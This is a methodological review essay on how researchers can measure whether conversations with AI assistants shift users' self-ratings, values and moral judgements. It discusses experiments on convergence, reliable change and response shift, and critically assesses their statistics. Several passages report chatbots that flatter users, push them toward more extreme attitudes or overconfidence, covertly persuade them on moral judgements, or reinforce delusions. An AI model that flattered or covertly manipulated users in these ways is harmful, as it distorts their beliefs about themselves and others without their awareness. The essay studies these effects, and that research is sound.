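*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured people's willingness to repair a conflict. Willingness is closer to behaviour than a rating of blame is, but harder to interpret as a belief. Someone may decide not to apologise because they think the other person was wrong, or because they expect the apology to go badly.

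Small changes in wording can also spoil a comparison over time. At the start of their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked how inclined people were to seek personal advice from "an AI chatbot" rather than from others. In the weekly surveys, they asked about the particular chatbot each person had been using. They left the starting answers out of their main analysis because the two questions measured different things, though including them led to the same conclusion. The measure was also the difference between two inclinations, which can shrink because people become more inclined to ask the chatbot or less inclined to ask others. Only the second is a change in social beliefs, so a study should report both inclinations separately.

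### Putting a number on convergence

To test whether users come to see themselves as more like the assistant, researchers need a measure of how far apart two sets of trait ratings are. Li and colleagues used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences trait by trait and ignores their direction:

D(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₂₀ − y₂₀|

where x₁ and y₁ are the two ratings on the first trait, and so on. Their index of convergence is the change in a person's distance from the assistant:

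convergence = D(before, assistant) − D(after, assistant)

For example, with only three traits, the assistant's profile might be 80 for cheerful, 70 for organised and 10 for jealous. A user who rates themselves 60, 75 and 30 before the conversation is 20 + 5 + 20 = 45 points from that profile. If they rate themselves 66, 75 and 26 afterwards, the distance is 14 + 5 + 16 = 35, so they have converged by 10 points.

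Li and colleagues obtained the assistant's profile by having GPT-4o fill in the questionnaire 100 times and averaging its answers. The index only requires this profile to match how the assistant comes across to users, so it can be used without settling whether a language model has a personality. The profile does seem to match, since participants' average ratings of the chatbot correlated with it at 0.95 across the 20 traits.

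A bigger difficulty is that GPT-4o's profile describes a very agreeable character. It scores above 65 on all twelve positive traits and below the average participant on all eight negative ones. Anyone who describes themselves more favourably the second time will therefore tend to move towards GPT-4o's profile, whatever the reason. In Li and colleagues' data, average self-ratings fell on all eight negative traits. The chatbot's character may have caused this, but people often report fewer negative qualities when they answer the same questions again.

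Li and colleagues reply that everyone answered twice, yet only those who discussed personal topics converged significantly. This is good evidence that retesting isn't the whole explanation, though talking about treasured memories might simply have put people in a better mood. A stronger test would use two assistants with different characters, say one exuberant and one reserved, and check whether each group moves closer to its own assistant than to the other one, because retesting and good mood should shift both groups in the same direction.

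### What counts as a change in one person

Nobody gives exactly the same answers twice, so a small change in one person's score may be measurement error. The usual test for a reliable change comes from Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax, and *suddengains*, a description of software for analysing therapy data, sets out the formula. It needs the scale's standard deviation and its reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose these are 15 points and 0.80:

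- The typical error in one score is 15 × √(1 − 0.80), or about 6.7 points.
- A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is √(2 × 6.7²), or about 9.5 points.
- Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 18.6 points. If errors follow a bell curve, only 5% of people who haven't changed will exceed it in either direction.

An average shift of 2 points is far too small for a questionnaire to detect in any individual user, and the convergence that Li and colleagues found was even smaller, at little more than one point per trait. The same questionnaire can reveal such a shift in a large enough group, because individual errors mostly cancel out in an average.

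Counting reliable changes can still help distinguish a small change in everyone from a large change in a few. If nobody in a group of 1,000 had changed, about 25 people would appear to rise reliably on the same scale and about 25 to fall reliably. If everyone had risen by 2 points, the counts would be about 40 and 15. If 50 people had risen by 40 points and the rest had stayed the same, the average rise would also be 2 points, but the counts would be about 73 and 24.

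A more reliable scale lowers the threshold, which would be about 13 points at a reliability of 0.90. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a distress questionnaire for stroke patients, notes that researchers disagree about how to estimate reliability. One common estimate, Cronbach's alpha, is based on how well the questions agree on a single occasion. It doesn't account for day-to-day fluctuations, so it can make the threshold too low for scores taken months apart. Even a change well above the threshold may not be due to the assistant, since people also change when they move house or lose a job.

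### How scores move without a change in belief

Extreme scores are partly luck, so they tend to be less extreme the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. If a scale has an average of 60 and a reliability of 0.80, people who score 90 will average about 84 on a retest, because only 80% of their 30-point lead reflects a real difference. People who score 30 will average about 36. If the assistant's profile is at 65, both groups will appear to have moved six points towards it. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, warn that studies of social conformity can mistake this pattern for people giving in to a group.

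Regression to the mean cancels out across a whole sample, because some people's scores move toward the middle by chance while others' move away from it. It becomes a problem when researchers recruit people with extreme scores, such as very low self-esteem, or report that the users who differed most from the assistant converged most. Researchers can correct for this with a randomly assigned control group. As *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* explains, the control group's scores regress just as much, so the difference between the groups excludes the effect.

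Mood can affect many answers at once. After a pleasant conversation, people may rate themselves as kinder, more confident and less jealous, and their friends as nicer. A control group that has an equally pleasant conversation about something impersonal might reveal this effect, but one that just waits won't. Researchers can also measure mood separately and repeat the questionnaire the next day.

Participants who guess the hypothesis may give the answers they think the researchers want. Rahman and colleagues told people that their study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and revealed its real purpose only at the end. Li and colleagues waited until the end to ask whether people had noticed a change in themselves, so that the question could not influence the other answers. A study's purpose is harder to hide when the assistant is blatantly flattering, but asking participants afterwards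 what they thought the study was about at least shows how many guessed.

Answering the same questions repeatedly can change how people answer them. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that question people many times over days or weeks. People often report stronger negative feelings at the start than later, for no apparent reason. They may also become careless. In one study, the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires in a week. These effects are probably smaller with monthly questionnaires. A control group that answers equally often removes much of the problem, but perhaps not all, because *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found that first answers differ from later ones in how much they vary as well as in their average.

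Response shift is harder to remove because the person's understanding of the question changes. The systematic review *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes three forms. Someone's standards can change, so that they now rate the same behaviour 60 for patience instead of 70. They can weight the parts of a concept differently, for example by coming to think that being a good friend depends more on listening than on practical help. Or they can redefine the concept.

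The term "response shift" dates from 1979, when George Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they said the course had helped them. The researchers suspected that it had changed what people counted as dogmatic. They proposed asking participants at the end to rate how dogmatic they had been at the start, so that both ratings would use the same standard. This "then-test" depends on memory, which is a weakness in a study of assistants that remind users of their past.

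A control group doesn't solve the problem if the assistant causes the response shift, because the shift then affects only its users. Researchers can also have everyone rate a fixed description of a stranger. If the assistant's users give the stranger a lower score for patience too, their standards have probably risen. Questions about specific events, such as how often someone raised their voice that week, are less affected by changing standards. A higher standard may still matter, because a mother who now thinks she isn't patient enough may treat herself accordingly, even if she is as patient as before.

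### When the assistant supplied the words

Suppose an assistant infers from a woman's messages that she is anxious. For two months it asks what is making her anxious and suggests ways to manage her anxiety. She then describes herself as anxious in a questionnaire. The company could conclude that the assistant was right, but she may have picked up the word from the assistant.

Kim's *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* points out that this kind of agreement has several possible causes. The assistant may have detected anxiety the user already had, or made her more anxious. It may have changed only how she interprets her feelings, or how she talks about them. The questionnaire gives the same result in each case. If users who are told they are anxious later say so equally often whether or not they were anxious to begin with, their agreement is not evidence that the assistant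 was right.

A similar problem exists in medicine. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* notes that teaching patients about their condition can change how they answer questions about their symptoms. For example, patients may count physical complaints as part of depression after treatment but not before.

A correct prediction can also look wrong because the system helped prevent the outcome. In one of Kim's examples, a system correctly predicts that someone is at risk of withdrawing from other people and helps them become more sociable. A system that instead recommended fewer unfamiliar activities might make the person withdraw, and its prediction would then look accurate.

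Answers contaminated by an assistant's descriptions of users are poor evidence that the assistant understood them, but they can be good evidence of drift. If researchers assign descriptions to users at random, and users later apply those descriptions to themselves, the assistant has changed at least how those users describe themselves.

Friends' ratings provide an outside check if the friends haven't seen the assistant's description of the user. They are most useful for visible traits such as talkativeness or punctuality, and least useful for private feelings. The ratings are still not fully independent, because a friend may have spent two months hearing the user talk about anxiety.

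Behaviour can reveal changes that people don't report. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how much they had disclosed to a chatbot and also counted the disclosures in their messages. People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions reported no more disclosure than others, but the count rose faster in their conversations. Rahman and colleagues compared the advice participants wrote with the messages the chatbot had sent them, and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words with the participant's own conversation, which is direct evidence that the assistant's language carried over. Behaviour can also be ambiguous. Someone may phone a friend less often because they think less of the friend or because they are busy.

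The best protection is to assess people before the assistant describes them, and to store its later inferences separately. Kim recommends comparing three conditions: the system makes an inference but keeps it hidden, shows it without acting on it, or acts on it. If users come to agree with the inference only after seeing it, seeing it probably caused the agreement. Later assessments should avoid the assistant's wording, and any interviewer should be someone who hasn't read the user model. Switching the assistant off for the final questionnaire isn't enough, because the user still remembers two months of conversations.

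### Deciding whether a change is bad

Once researchers have established that a belief changed, they can apply four tests to decide whether the change was bad.

Accuracy is the most direct measure. If a student comes to think they are good at statistics, an exam can show whether they are right. If a man decides that his sister is ignoring him out of spite, researchers can ask her, although she may not be candid. For beliefs about personality traits, the average rating of several friends is a reasonable though imperfect criterion. Researchers can't check values this way, since no exam can show how much someone ought to care about achievement.

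Awareness is whether the person knows that their belief changed and what changed it. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics in Li and colleagues' experiment, 33 (72%) said they had noticed no change in their self-concept. The average shift was so small that many of them may have been right. It is normal not to know how one came to believe something, but lack of awareness matters mainly because people can't dispute an influence they haven't noticed.

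A person endorses a change on reflection if they still accept it after learning what it was and how it came about. This is a stricter test than whether they like the assistant. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 55% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose after three short chats, without being told what weeks of use might do to their satisfaction with other people.

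The last test is reversibility, or whether the belief reverts when the person stops using the assistant or hears the missing facts. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found had largely disappeared by the next task, minutes later. A temporary change is usually less serious, but a person can resign from a job or end a friendship while it lasts.

These tests often give conflicting results. Someone may learn from an assistant that they interrupt people constantly, which is true but which they would rather not believe. Another user may knowingly and contentedly adopt a false belief about a friend. A lasting change would be a warning sign only in the second case. Accuracy should therefore count for more than endorsement or reversibility when there is an outside criterion for judging it.

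Researchers have to rely more on endorsement when they assess changes in values, and endorsement is the test that the assistant can most easily distort. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system converts a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. He would approve of his conversion afterwards but would have rejected it beforehand. Asking people only afterwards favours whatever changed them, while asking only beforehand would count every unforeseen change in their values as damage. Researchers can ask at both points and report any disagreement, but they cannot settle by measurement which answer should prevail.

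## Testing whether a conversation changes how users see themselves

The simplest way to look for drift is to have people describe themselves, talk to an assistant once, and describe themselves again. Researchers ran several such experiments in 2025 and 2026, and all found some change minutes after the conversation. Only two checked whether the change lasted, and their results differed. None of the assistants remembered earlier conversations with the user, so these experiments show what an assistant can do without memory.

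### Treasured memories and internet cats

Li and colleagues randomly assigned 92 American adults to discuss either personal or impersonal topics with GPT-4o. Participants picked questions from a list, such as "What is your most treasured memory?" in the personal group and "Why are cats so popular on the internet?" in the impersonal group. The researchers told GPT-4o to reply in short, conversational sentences but did not assign it a personality. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

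In the personal group, the average distance between people's self-ratings and GPT-4o's profile fell from 4.188 to 3.832, summed over 20 traits that each run from 0 to 1. On the 100-point slider that participants used, the average gap per trait fell by about 1.8 points, from 20.9 to 19.2. The impersonal group moved 0.8 points closer, which could be chance. The difference between the groups, about one point per trait, was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

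GPT-4o probably didn't cause this by describing people, because explicit descriptions seem to have been rare. A keyword search found the names of the 20 traits in only about a dozen of the 1,919 conversational turns, though it would have missed a remark such as "you sound like a warm person".

The paper reports an effect size of 0.51 for convergence in the whole sample, which would usually be called medium. That figure is the average convergence divided by how much convergence varied from person to person. Relative to how widely people differ in their distance from GPT-4o, the shift in the personal group was 0.22, a small effect.

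People's answers also moved away from GPT-4o a lot. Across both groups, the average person's ratings changed by a total of 1.568, or 7.8 points per trait, while the net movement towards GPT-4o was 0.251, or 1.3 points per trait. About 58% of all the movement was therefore towards GPT-4o and 42% was away from it. If people had just answered inconsistently, the split would have been about even. So there was a real tendency towards GPT-4o, but movement away from it offset most of the movement towards it.

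### Convergence or a better mood

Li and colleagues conclude that users' self-concepts move towards the personality an assistant displays. Their experiment can't establish this, because everyone talked to the same assistant with the same personality, and no control group answered the questions twice without a conversation in between. Participants may instead have come to see themselves more favourably, which would also have brought them closer to GPT-4o's flattering profile.

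The trait averages fit this alternative well. Ratings on the eight negative traits fell by 3.8 points on average, while ratings on the twelve positive traits rose by only 1.1. Some of the largest changes were on traits closely related to mood. Ratings for "cranky" and "hot-tempered" each fell by 6 points, and ratings for "enthusiastic" rose by 5. Several of the personal topics would cheer most people up, such as what they are most grateful for and which accomplishment makes them proudest.

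Convergence and a more favourable self-image predict different results on only four traits, the positive ones on which participants initially rated themselves above GPT-4o. Their self-ratings on these traits should have fallen if they were converging towards GPT-4o, and risen if they were just feeling better about themselves.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after | Direction |
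|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | Away from GPT-4o |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | Away from GPT-4o |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | Towards GPT-4o |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | Towards GPT-4o |

Two averages moved towards GPT-4o and two moved away, so the comparison favours neither explanation. It is also a weak test because the averages combine both topic groups and can hide convergence if people above and below GPT-4o's rating both moved closer to it. Li and colleagues could run a better test on their existing data by checking whether ratings that started more favourable than GPT-4o's fell further in the personal group than in the impersonal one. Regression to the mean should affect both groups equally.

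Other results in the paper don't settle the question either. People who converged more enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues attribute this to a feeling of sharing the assistant's outlook, but people in a good mood would probably rate both the conversation and themselves more favourably. Longer conversations were associated with more convergence (a correlation of 0.25), but participants could stop after five minutes, so those who were enjoying themselves may have kept talking. If people had moved a fixed fraction of the way towards GPT-4o, those who started furthest away should have moved the most. Li and colleagues found no significant relationship between starting distance and movement, although a weak one could easily go undetected in a sample of 92.

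### Whether users became more alike

If millions of people moved towards the same assistant, they would also become more like each other. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing every pair of participants in the personal group. The average distance within a pair fell from 5.319 to 5.065, or about 5%, and they report overwhelming statistical evidence for the change.

That evidence is much weaker than it looks, because the test treats the 1,035 pairs formed by the 46 participants as independent observations. Each person belongs to 45 pairs, so if one unusual participant gives more typical answers the second time, 45 distances shrink at once. The 5% estimate may still be right, but its uncertainty should be based on 46 people rather than 1,035 pairs. A sound test would repeatedly resample participants, along with all their pairs, and measure how much the estimate varies.

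Questionnaire answers can also become more alike even when people aren't influencing one another or copying an assistant. Ratings can't go below zero, so if everyone reports being less jealous and less stingy, their answers bunch together at the bottom of the scale.

### An experiment that could settle it

Comparing an exuberant assistant with a reserved one would help distinguish convergence from the effect of a better mood. Suppose the exuberant assistant scores 90 for "outgoing", the reserved one scores 20, and all users start by rating themselves 50. If a pleasant chat raises every self-rating to 55, users in the exuberant group end up 5 points closer to their assistant and users in the reserved group end up 5 points further from theirs, so the average convergence is zero. If users do converge, self-ratings might rise to 55 in the exuberant group and fall to 45 in the reserved group,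 leaving both groups 5 points closer to their assistants.

It is easy to give a model a distinct personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), researchers instructed one version of a model to be extraverted and another to be introverted, and the two scored 5.00 and 1.27 on a five-point extraversion scale. But the instruction changed other traits too, and the extraverted version also came across as more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded, and less prone to negative emotions. If such an assistant put users in a better mood than the introverted one did, a change in how they saw themselves could be due to mood but be mistaken for convergence with its personality.

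Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing traits that are equally appealing at both ends, such as careful planning versus spontaneity. They should also measure mood directly and have users rate the assistant's personality to check that it came across as intended. Subtle personalities are harder to produce than strong ones. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), which reports three experiments with conversational agents, medium levels of a trait were difficult to achieve, and a model instructed to be humorous joked in almost every reply.

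The experiment would also need a group that answers the questionnaire twice without a conversation, and a follow-up at least a day later. About 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Li and colleagues' two topic groups. Recruiting more would be safer, because the first estimate of an effect is often too high. No published experiment appears to have varied an assistant's personality and then measured whether users' self-ratings moved toward it.

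### Flattery and overconfidence

Experiments that vary how agreeable an assistant is provide better evidence that its behaviour can change self-ratings. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. In the first, three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), the chatbot was instructed to validate one group's views and to question another's, and it had no special instructions for the third. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used the newer GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

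After talking about politics with the sycophantic chatbot, people became more likely to think they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Retesting can't explain this change, because people in every group answered the same questions. The result doesn't support convergence in particular, since flattery could raise self-ratings whatever personality the assistant displays.

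*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot also made political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme (further from the middle of the scale) and made people 4.04 points more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so results from a chatbot told to flatter may overstate the effects of ordinary use.

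The third experiment separated flattery from selective evidence. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disputed the user's view. Attitudes diverged only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation explained why people enjoyed talking to the sycophantic chatbots. These results agree with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the balance of arguments predicts decisions better than flattery does.

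Self-ratings may change for different reasons than political attitudes do. One-sided facts about gun control don't give people a reason to think they are unusually empathetic, so validation is the more likely cause of the rise in better-than-average ratings. People may have taken the chatbot's approval as evidence of their own good judgement, or the approval may just have felt good. If validation is the cause, giving people the missing facts would do little to correct their view of themselves, even if it moderated their politics.

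Participants were poor judges of the chatbots' influence. They saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. It is unclear how long the higher self-ratings last after a single chat, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on similar ratings after three weeks of use.

### A shift in values that faded

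Rahman and colleagues tested whether an assistant could change people's values without flattering them or arguing for anything. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas, each of which set the stranger's own interests against obligations to others. One stranger had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Another provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability and wanted to move out.

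Participants worked through three dilemmas and answered questions about their own values after each one. Three groups of 50 discussed only the second dilemma with AI, using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The control group instead read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the three models' summaries of the considerations in the dilemma.

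The conversations shifted people's priorities from a social focus towards a personal one. Compared with the control group, the effect size was 0.37 for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT, but the differences between products could be due to chance. Most of the change came from self-enhancement (achievement and power), which rose by more than half a point on a six-point scale.

After the third dilemma, which people tackled without AI, the groups no longer differed reliably, partly because the control group had changed too. Rahman and colleagues calculated how far each group's average had moved around the circle of values since the start. The three groups that chatted had moved 0.36 to 0.41 points right after the conversation, and were still 0.22 to 0.24 points from where they began after the third dilemma. By then the control group had moved 0.17 points. The effect of chatting faded,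 since personal focus fell significantly in all three chat groups, but people did not fully return to their original values. Without a control group, the researchers could have mistaken the remaining movement for a lasting effect of AI.

It isn't clear what caused the initial shift. Rahman and colleagues suggest that commercial models lean towards the values of Western, individualistic societies, which would explain why three products moved people in the same direction, but their experiment doesn't test this. The groups that chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, so the shift might come from thinking harder about a personal conflict, with or without an assistant. Participants who reused more of the assistant's language in their advice did not shift more, so the results don't support the idea that repeating that language changed their values.

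The experiment also offers a better test of whether users become more alike. Rahman and colleagues measured how far each person was from the average of their own group, and checked the result by shuffling people, not pairs, between groups. They found no sign that people who chatted came to rank their values more similarly. The groups had moved in the same direction, but people can all shift the same way without getting closer to each other. After the third task, people in the groups that chatted did differ less in how sharply they distinguished between important and unimportant values, but they still disagreed about which values were important.

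### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that tried to change people's moral judgments. They showed 53 young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the same act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, and for the other four it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Forty-seven participants rated all eight acts again about two weeks later.

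The chatbot, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, had access to each participant's first rating. This one number was in effect its model of the user. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, but this result comes from only 26 people because the others had rated none of the relevant acts low enough. Ratings barely changed on average after the unrelated chats. The paper also reports very large effect sizes, but the largest is 2.07 in the abstract and 2.27 in the results section, so the average ratings are a better guide.

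Regression to the mean is a serious concern here, because the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction that extreme ratings tend to move by themselves. To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the acts in the control condition into those that people had initially rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Right after the chats, the ratings the chatbot targeted had changed significantly more than control ratings that started on the same side of the scale, so the immediate effect seems to be real.

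The two-week result is less certain. Control ratings that started high also fell significantly over that period, so some of the leniency at the end would probably have appeared without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues point out that the targeted ratings stayed down, but this only compares the second rating with the third. A better test of how much of the chatbot's influence survived would compare the total change in targeted ratings since the first rating with the total change for control acts that started equally high. The paper's overall measure of persuasion doesn't solve the problem, because it counts any move towards the middle as persuasion in the targeted conversations but lets rises and falls cancel out in the control condition.

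Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice the attempts to persuade them. But people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is arguing for something, so asking participants directly whether they noticed would have been more informative. The title also overstates what the experiment measured, since a person who becomes more forgiving of one nepotistic manager has not necessarily changed their moral values.

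### Why some changes might last

Rahman and colleagues found that the effect of a conversation had disappeared by the next task, while Teng and colleagues found signs of an effect after two weeks. Their experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the different results.

One difference between the two experiments is whether the assistant argued for a conclusion. Doubao gave people reasons to revise a judgement, and they could remember those reasons later. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini helped people weigh considerations without taking a side, which may have brought certain values to mind for a few minutes without giving anyone a reason to hold them more strongly. Other research also suggests that values can change for weeks when an intervention sets out to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise by Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014), designed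 to make people care more about others, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which conformity to other people's opinions lasted no more than three days. They suggest that AI may have a more lasting influence than people do, but the effect could have lasted longer because people heard arguments rather than just learning what others thought.

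The studies also differed in whether they repeated their questions. Participants in Hong Kong judged the same eight acts each time, so they could recall their last answer and repeat it. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions at every stage, so they could detect a shift only if it carried over to a different situation. The Hong Kong results suggest that persuasion may not carry over very far. Participants there also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, which the chatbot hadn't been told to influence. The overall effect on these ratings was small straight after the conversation and undetectable two weeks later.

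The control conditions differ as well. In Rahman and colleagues' study, one group discussed a dilemma and the control group read about the same one. Teng and colleagues compared conversations about a moral question with conversations about cats and dogs, so they can't tell how much of the change came from the chatbot's arguments and how much from spending five minutes thinking about the act. An impartial conversation about the same act would have been a fairer control.

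If arguments make a change last, a reasoned claim about the user should affect their self-concept for longer than an assistant's general warmth, which should have only a brief effect. For example, an assistant might say, "You've described three times this month when you stayed calm with your children, so I think you're more patient than you give yourself credit for." The user can recall that evidence the next time they doubt their patience. An assistant with memory can make such a claim much more easily than one without.

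Researchers could test this by having people discuss their patience with an assistant that argues they are patient, an assistant that considers the evidence on both sides, or an assistant that talks about something else. An hour, a day and two weeks later, they would ask the original question again, along with new ones about how the person would react in particular situations. If only the answers to the original question stayed higher, people might be repeating what they had said before. If the answers to the new questions were higher too, the belief itself had probably shifted.

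Newer models have replaced all the models in these experiments, which affects some findings more than others. Rathje and colleagues and Teng and colleagues told their chatbots to flatter or persuade, and a newer model could follow the same instructions, probably with more skill. Rahman and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in a neutral role, so their result depends on which considerations those models emphasised. Li and colleagues' result depends most on a particular model, because users' self-ratings appeared to move toward GPT-4o's own profile. An assistant with a drier or more critical manner might leave users' self-ratings unchanged or lower them.

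## Testing what profiles, stories and simulated selves do to the people they describe

Some AI systems show people a version of themselves. ChatGPT and Gemini display summaries of what they have gathered about a user, mental health platforms offer to rewrite users' negative thoughts, and researchers have built chatbots that play the user at 60. Because users can see these descriptions, the systems should be well suited to testing whether people come to believe what AI tells them about themselves. But most experiments have measured whether people accept the description or how they feel afterwards, and few have checked what people believe about themselves later.

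### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

The classic demonstration of the Barnum effect is an experiment the psychologist Bertram Forer published in 1949. He gave 39 of his students a personality test, and a week later each received what looked like an individual result. Forer had given everyone the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, including that they were critical of themselves and had a lot of unused ability. On average, the students rated the description's accuracy 4.3 out of 5.

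The students were partly right, since most people are critical of themselves, but they wrongly thought the test had shown something particular to them.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) describes a similar experiment with AI as one of the supposed sources. The 238 participants gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game. Each then read three predictions about their future investing, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality and one on an AI analysis of how they had played. Lee and collaborators had actually written all the predictions in advance, using ChatGPT to produce variations on their first versions. A random half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the rest read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

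The flattering AI prediction scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity, roughly the same as the personality prediction and 0.7 points more than the astrological one. Participants rated it even higher for personalisation, although nothing in it depended on them. Unflattering predictions scored 1.2 points lower for validity, just below the middle of the scale. More analytical thinkers were not significantly more sceptical. People may have preferred the flattering version because it was pleasant or matched how they already saw themselves, as self-verification theory predicts. Delusional conversations in which a chatbot tells a user that they have been specially chosen are a far more extreme case of flattery.

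Users' own reports are a poor guide to how well an AI system knows them. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of people who use the Chinese model DeepSeek for fortune-telling, notes that many of those who give a clear verdict on social media call it highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this to the Barnum effect and to selective reporting, because people are more likely to post about a reading that was astonishingly accurate than one that was wrong and unremarkable.

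An assistant with memory is harder to judge because it mixes specific facts with guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a way to separate them. Researchers give a model a few facts about a user and ask it to describe, for example, the user's home or main source of stress. A second model checks the reply against the supplied facts and the user's full profile, which separates claims the first model had grounds for from guesses that happened to be true.

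### Whether people change to fit the label

Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek (2016) went beyond ratings of accuracy and measured how online advertisements changed people's views of themselves. Someone who knows that a company chose an advertisement based on their browsing can infer what the company thinks of them. Participants who believed that an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product had been chosen this way rated themselves as more environmentally conscious than people who saw the same advertisement without that belief. Their new self-view also affected what they intended to buy. The effect appeared only when the implied label plausibly fitted their past behaviour.

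An assistant's suggestions could work the same way. If the assistant recommends the cautious option and says the recommendation is based on past chats, the user may conclude that they come across as cautious. Telling people about personalisation gives them a chance to object, but could also make the label more noticeable.

To separate the effect of a label from the effect of accurate information, researchers need to give some people the wrong profile. Suppose one group sees their own profiles, a second sees other users' profiles presented as their own, and a third sees none. If the second group finds the profiles as accurate as the first group does, the profiles contain little that is specific to anyone. If the second group's self-ratings then move towards the traits in those profiles, people are adopting labels whether or not the labels are true.

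Researchers can also assign a single trait at random. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a profile calls someone a planner or an improviser, and a week later the "planners" rate themselves 58 out of 100 for planning and the "improvisers" 52. Unless the six-point gap arose by chance, the label caused it. Among people who received their own profiles, the gap might be 25 points, but most of it would have existed before anyone wrote the profiles.

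False profiles are risky because telling people the truth afterwards may not undo the effect. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after learning that the scores were invented, students given high scores rated themselves better at the task than students given low scores did. Explaining that such beliefs tend to linger helped much more than just retracting the score. A safer design avoids deception by using well-supported statements. Researchers could collect several about each person, show the person a random half, and check whether self-ratings change more on the traits shown than on those held back.

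### Rewriting someone's story

A list of traits leaves out much of how people understand themselves. The psychologist Dan McAdams uses the term narrative identity for the evolving story a person tells about their life. This story connects the past they remember with the future they imagine, and gives their life some unity and purpose. Two people might both call themselves anxious, but one might tell a story of getting over it and the other a story of decline.

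Therapists sometimes change such stories on purpose. In cognitive reframing, a client learns to replace a harmful interpretation of an event with a more balanced one. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, studied software that does this automatically. They asked 28 people, 27 of them graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account more constructively, still in the first person, and participants rated both versions.

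On five-point scales, participants rated the rewritten text as less true to their current selves (an average change of −1.29) and less like their own work (−1.93). They rated it somewhat closer to the person they wanted to be (+0.61), and just over half reported a rise. Negative emotions fell by 0.61 points, while positive emotions hardly changed.

Interviews help explain the mixture. One participant said that reading the new version aloud was like affirming that they would do what it described. Another found it so positive that it made "my dark side seem even darker". Some accepted the advice but objected to getting it in their own voice, and one of them asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" When participants could edit the text, one deleted a promise to "commit" to embracing their identity because they weren't confident enough to say it.

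The loss of ownership is weak evidence about AI in particular, since most people would feel the same about a text that a friend had rewritten. The study also had no control group, so the negative emotions might have eased because participants wrote about the problem or because a few minutes passed. Participants also rated a text, not themselves. Yang and colleagues do show that people often notice when a rewritten story doesn't fit them, which gives them a chance to reject it.

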